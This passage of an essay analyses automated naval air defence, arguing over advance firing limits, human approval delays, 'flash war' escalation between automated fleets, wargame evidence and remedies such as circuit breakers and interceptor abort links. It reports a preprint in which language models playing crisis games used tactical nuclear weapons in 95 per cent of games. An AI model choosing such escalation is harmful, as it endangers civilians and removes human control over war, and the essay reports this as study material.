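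That last question is a valid objection to advance limits, but it applies equally to late approval. An officer who approves a shot after reading software's conclusions on a screen may have less independent information than the captain had that morning.

The close-in gun is the clearest counterexample to the premise, because limits set in advance give people more control over it than a hurried approval does. When a slow missile is five seconds away, an operator who takes two seconds to approve uses up 40 per cent of the time and learns almost nothing about the target. A fast missile hits before the approval comes. A captain who restricts the gun to fast objects from seaward, and orders the crew to hold its fire before each helicopter landing, uses knowledge of what could be in the gun's path.

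Johnson's objection is more persuasive over days than over seconds, because an enemy can learn the limits. If the gun ignores everything slower than 200 m/s, the enemy can send slow drones. If it fires at anything fast and low, the enemy can send cheap decoys to use up its ammunition, since a Phalanx at its higher rate of fire has rounds for only about seven three-second bursts. The captain's rule can't adapt, so somebody has to notice the pattern and change the rule between attacks.

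The premise is closer to the truth for long-range interceptors, because a crew can still learn a lot about most aircraft after the captain has set the limits, as in the example of the returning jet.

### When two automated forces react to each other

All these replies cover only one ship and its settings. In *Hyperwar*, the American Security Project expects machines to take over tactical decisions while people keep the strategic ones. James Johnson doubts that anyone can separate the two, because a small tactical decision can have strategic effects. This danger is greater if the other side's forces are automated too.

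Suppose two rival navies send uncrewed vessels into the same strait. Navy A programs its vessels to point a fire-control radar, the kind that guides weapons, at anything that comes within 10 km. Navy B's vessels launch decoy drones when such a radar points at them. A's vessels shoot at small objects that fly towards them, and B's return fire at whatever fires at them. Each rule seemed defensive to the officers who approved it. But if vessels from the two navies drift within 10 km of each other, the four rules can lead from a radar signal to an exchange of missiles in perhaps a minute, without anyone having decided to attack.

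Scharre calls an escalation of this kind a "flash war", after the flash crashes of financial markets. On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour, as trading programs reacted to one another's sales. Regulators later introduced circuit breakers, which suspend trading in a share if its price moves too quickly. In a 2018 Foreign Policy article, Scharre pointed out that battlefields have no such fail-safe. The University of Pennsylvania's Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law draws the same parallel and recommends that armed forces build similar safeguards into their AI systems.

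American regulators found that during the 2010 crash, prices in a key futures market stopped falling after the exchange halted trading for five seconds. The exchange could impose this halt because all the orders passed through its computers, whereas nobody has the power to impose the proposed minimum pause on two hostile navies.

Simple arithmetic separates the effect of speed from the effect of the rules. If each response is g times as severe as the action it answers, n responses change the severity by a factor of gⁿ. If g is 1.2, twenty responses make the exchange about 38 times as severe. If g is 0.8, they reduce it to about 1 per cent of where it began. Whether the crisis grows therefore depends on g, which people choose when they write the rules. Speed determines how long they have to realise that they chose badly. Twenty responses take 20 seconds if machines respond once a second, and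 more than three hours if human staffs respond every ten minutes, although the staffs can also make the crisis worse in that time.

The analogy with markets is imperfect, mostly in ways that favour navies. A trading program can place another order at once, but a warship's missiles take minutes to arrive and eventually run out. According to Luisa Rodriguez's summary of the 80,000 Hours interview, Scharre expects the fastest and most dangerous automation in cyber war, where logistics don't slow anything down.

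Missile defence also differs from market trading because it doesn't affect the other side's ships. If two fleets automate only the shooting down of incoming missiles, neither can start a spiral. The risk begins when a rule allows automatic fire at the ship or aircraft that launched a missile, or when a defence system mistakes a crewed aircraft for a missile. Navies can therefore automate much of their defence with little risk of a flash war, provided they don't connect it to automatic retaliation.

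### What wargames have found

RAND, an American research institute, explored the problem in a wargame about a future conflict in East Asia. Players represented the United States, China and other countries, and commanded partly automated forces. They could change how autonomous their systems were, and some did so to signal resolve. Wong, Yurchak and colleagues (2020) concluded in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* that the speed of the autonomous systems had led to escalation the players did not intend.

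That gives Scharre's fear some support, but not much. We can't learn from one game how often this would happen, or whether the same players would have escalated anyway with crewed ships. The machines were also imaginary, so people had to decide how the machines would behave. Wong and colleagues call for games with more scenarios and suggest studying real cases in which autonomous systems fired on friendly or civilian targets.

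More generally, Heath (2023), in *Wargames Can't Tell Us How to Deter a Chinese Attack on Taiwan*, warns against using games that simulate combat to answer questions about deterrence and escalation control, because these political questions require different information. *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues, 2020) describes another RAND wargame, which compared remotely operated and fully autonomous ground vehicles in company-sized battles. It examined how well the vehicles would fight, not whether they would start a wider war.

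Later studies have mostly looked at how AI affects choices in a crisis. In CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, a study of crises between nuclear powers, players who lacked intelligence about the other side's algorithms were more likely to escalate, but only once the two states were already fighting. This suggests automation may do more to worsen a war than to start one.

*Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared 107 national security experts with language models in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models' choices broadly resembled the experts', but differed in particular actions and in how much force they favoured. A preprint by Kenneth Payne of King's College London gave more alarming results. He had three leading models play one another in 21 match-ups, and tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95 per cent of the games, according to War on the Rocks.

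Payne's design made the models reflect on the situation and forecast the opponent's move before acting, so haste does not explain why they escalated. If a model tends to choose escalation after reflecting, a pause helps only if a person uses it to overrule the model. The results are also weak evidence about combat systems like Aegis, which follow written rules and don't use a language model to decide when to fire.

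No published experiment appears to have tested two real naval combat systems against each other at full speed. The case for a flash war at sea therefore rests on a plausible mechanism, an analogy with markets and one suggestive game. This evidence justifies keeping automatic retaliation out of the rules, but it is too limited to estimate how likely such a war is.

### What the remedies would cost

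Viteznik's five-second floor would apply by default to lethal decisions about people and platforms such as ships and aircraft, but commanders could get waivers. She accepts that the floor would be a disadvantage against an opponent who attacks at machine speed.

In five seconds, a motorboat at 40 knots comes about 100 m closer and a jet at 250 m/s comes 1.25 km closer, which a ship can usually tolerate. A missile at 900 m/s would come 4.5 km closer, but the proposal exempts incoming missiles.

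However, the floor only sets how much time must pass, not how much attention each target must get. If ten boats attack together, the system can make ten recommendations at once, and all ten can wait out the same five seconds, which leaves the officer half a second for each boat. Giving each boat its own five seconds would take 50 seconds, and the boats would come about a kilometre closer in that time. A commander would then be tempted to use the waiver, so the officer would be most likely to lose this protection when most rushed.

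A navy can instead set its system to wait until the last useful moment before firing, which gives the officers the most time to decide. But waiting gives up the chance of a second shot, and it creates a queue when several missiles arrive together. If a ship can launch one interceptor every two seconds, eight interceptors take 14 seconds to launch. The officers have to approve the first launch at least 14 seconds before the last useful moment, or some of the later interceptors will launch too late.

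Limiting automatic fire to a narrow class of targets weakens a ship's defense less than it seems to, because the excluded threats are often slow. Suppose automatic fire covers only fast, low missiles, and 30 drones approach at 50 m/s from 20 km away. The officers have 400 seconds, or about 13 seconds for each drone. That is tolerable unless fast missiles arrive at the same time and the officers also have to watch the automatic system.

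Permission for automatic fire that is limited by time and area has to be renewed. If it lasts 20 minutes, someone has to renew it 72 times in a day of continuous danger. By the fiftieth renewal, the officer may be approving without looking, which makes the renewal another nominal check. The captain can reduce this risk by requiring a fresh report from the air controller each time, but then a late report may leave the ship without automatic defence just as an attack begins.

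A reliable way to abort an interceptor in flight would help more against fast missiles than any of these. In the earlier example, a crew that wanted two shots at the 900 m/s missile had no time to decide before the first launch, but the interceptor would then fly for about 11 seconds before reaching the missile. If the crew could always abort it, they could use those 11 seconds to decide whether to veto the shot, and the ship would still have time for a second one.

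Relying on supervisors to abort interceptors after launch would waste one on every false alarm, and it needs a radio link that the enemy might jam or imitate. Nervous supervisors would also abort some good shots. If they wrongly stopped one in 20, an interceptor's chance of hitting would fall from 70 per cent to 66.5 per cent. That reduction seems worth accepting when friendly aircraft are returning, but not when there are only missiles in the sky.

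None of these measures stops a rival's machines from reacting badly. That would take an agreement between navies. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at each other's ships, is a useful precedent. A modern version could require uncrewed vessels to keep their distance from other navies' ships and forbid them from automatically pointing fire-control radars at crewed ships. Such rules would lower g in the arithmetic above.

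A navy can see whether its rival is following rules on keeping a distance. A promise to have a person approve every attack is much harder to verify, since an officer can change a firing mode in seconds and a missile looks the same whether or not a person approved the launch. Keeping a distance makes surveillance poorer, however, and a narrow strait may not have enough room for it.

A navy could also adopt a circuit breaker without waiting for a rival to agree. After a first exchange of fire, its vessels would keep shooting down incoming missiles but would need a commander's order to attack again. By Hughes's model, this could lead to heavy losses, because the enemy might use the pause to fire a second salvo. Scharre thinks a total ban on autonomous weapons is unrealistic but considers circuit breakers vital.

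He also asks how anyone would end a war fought at superhuman speed. At sea, the difficulty may be reaching the weapons at all. A vessel that has lost its radio link won't receive a ceasefire order, however much time its commanders had to agree to the ceasefire, which is another reason to put a time limit on its permission to fire.
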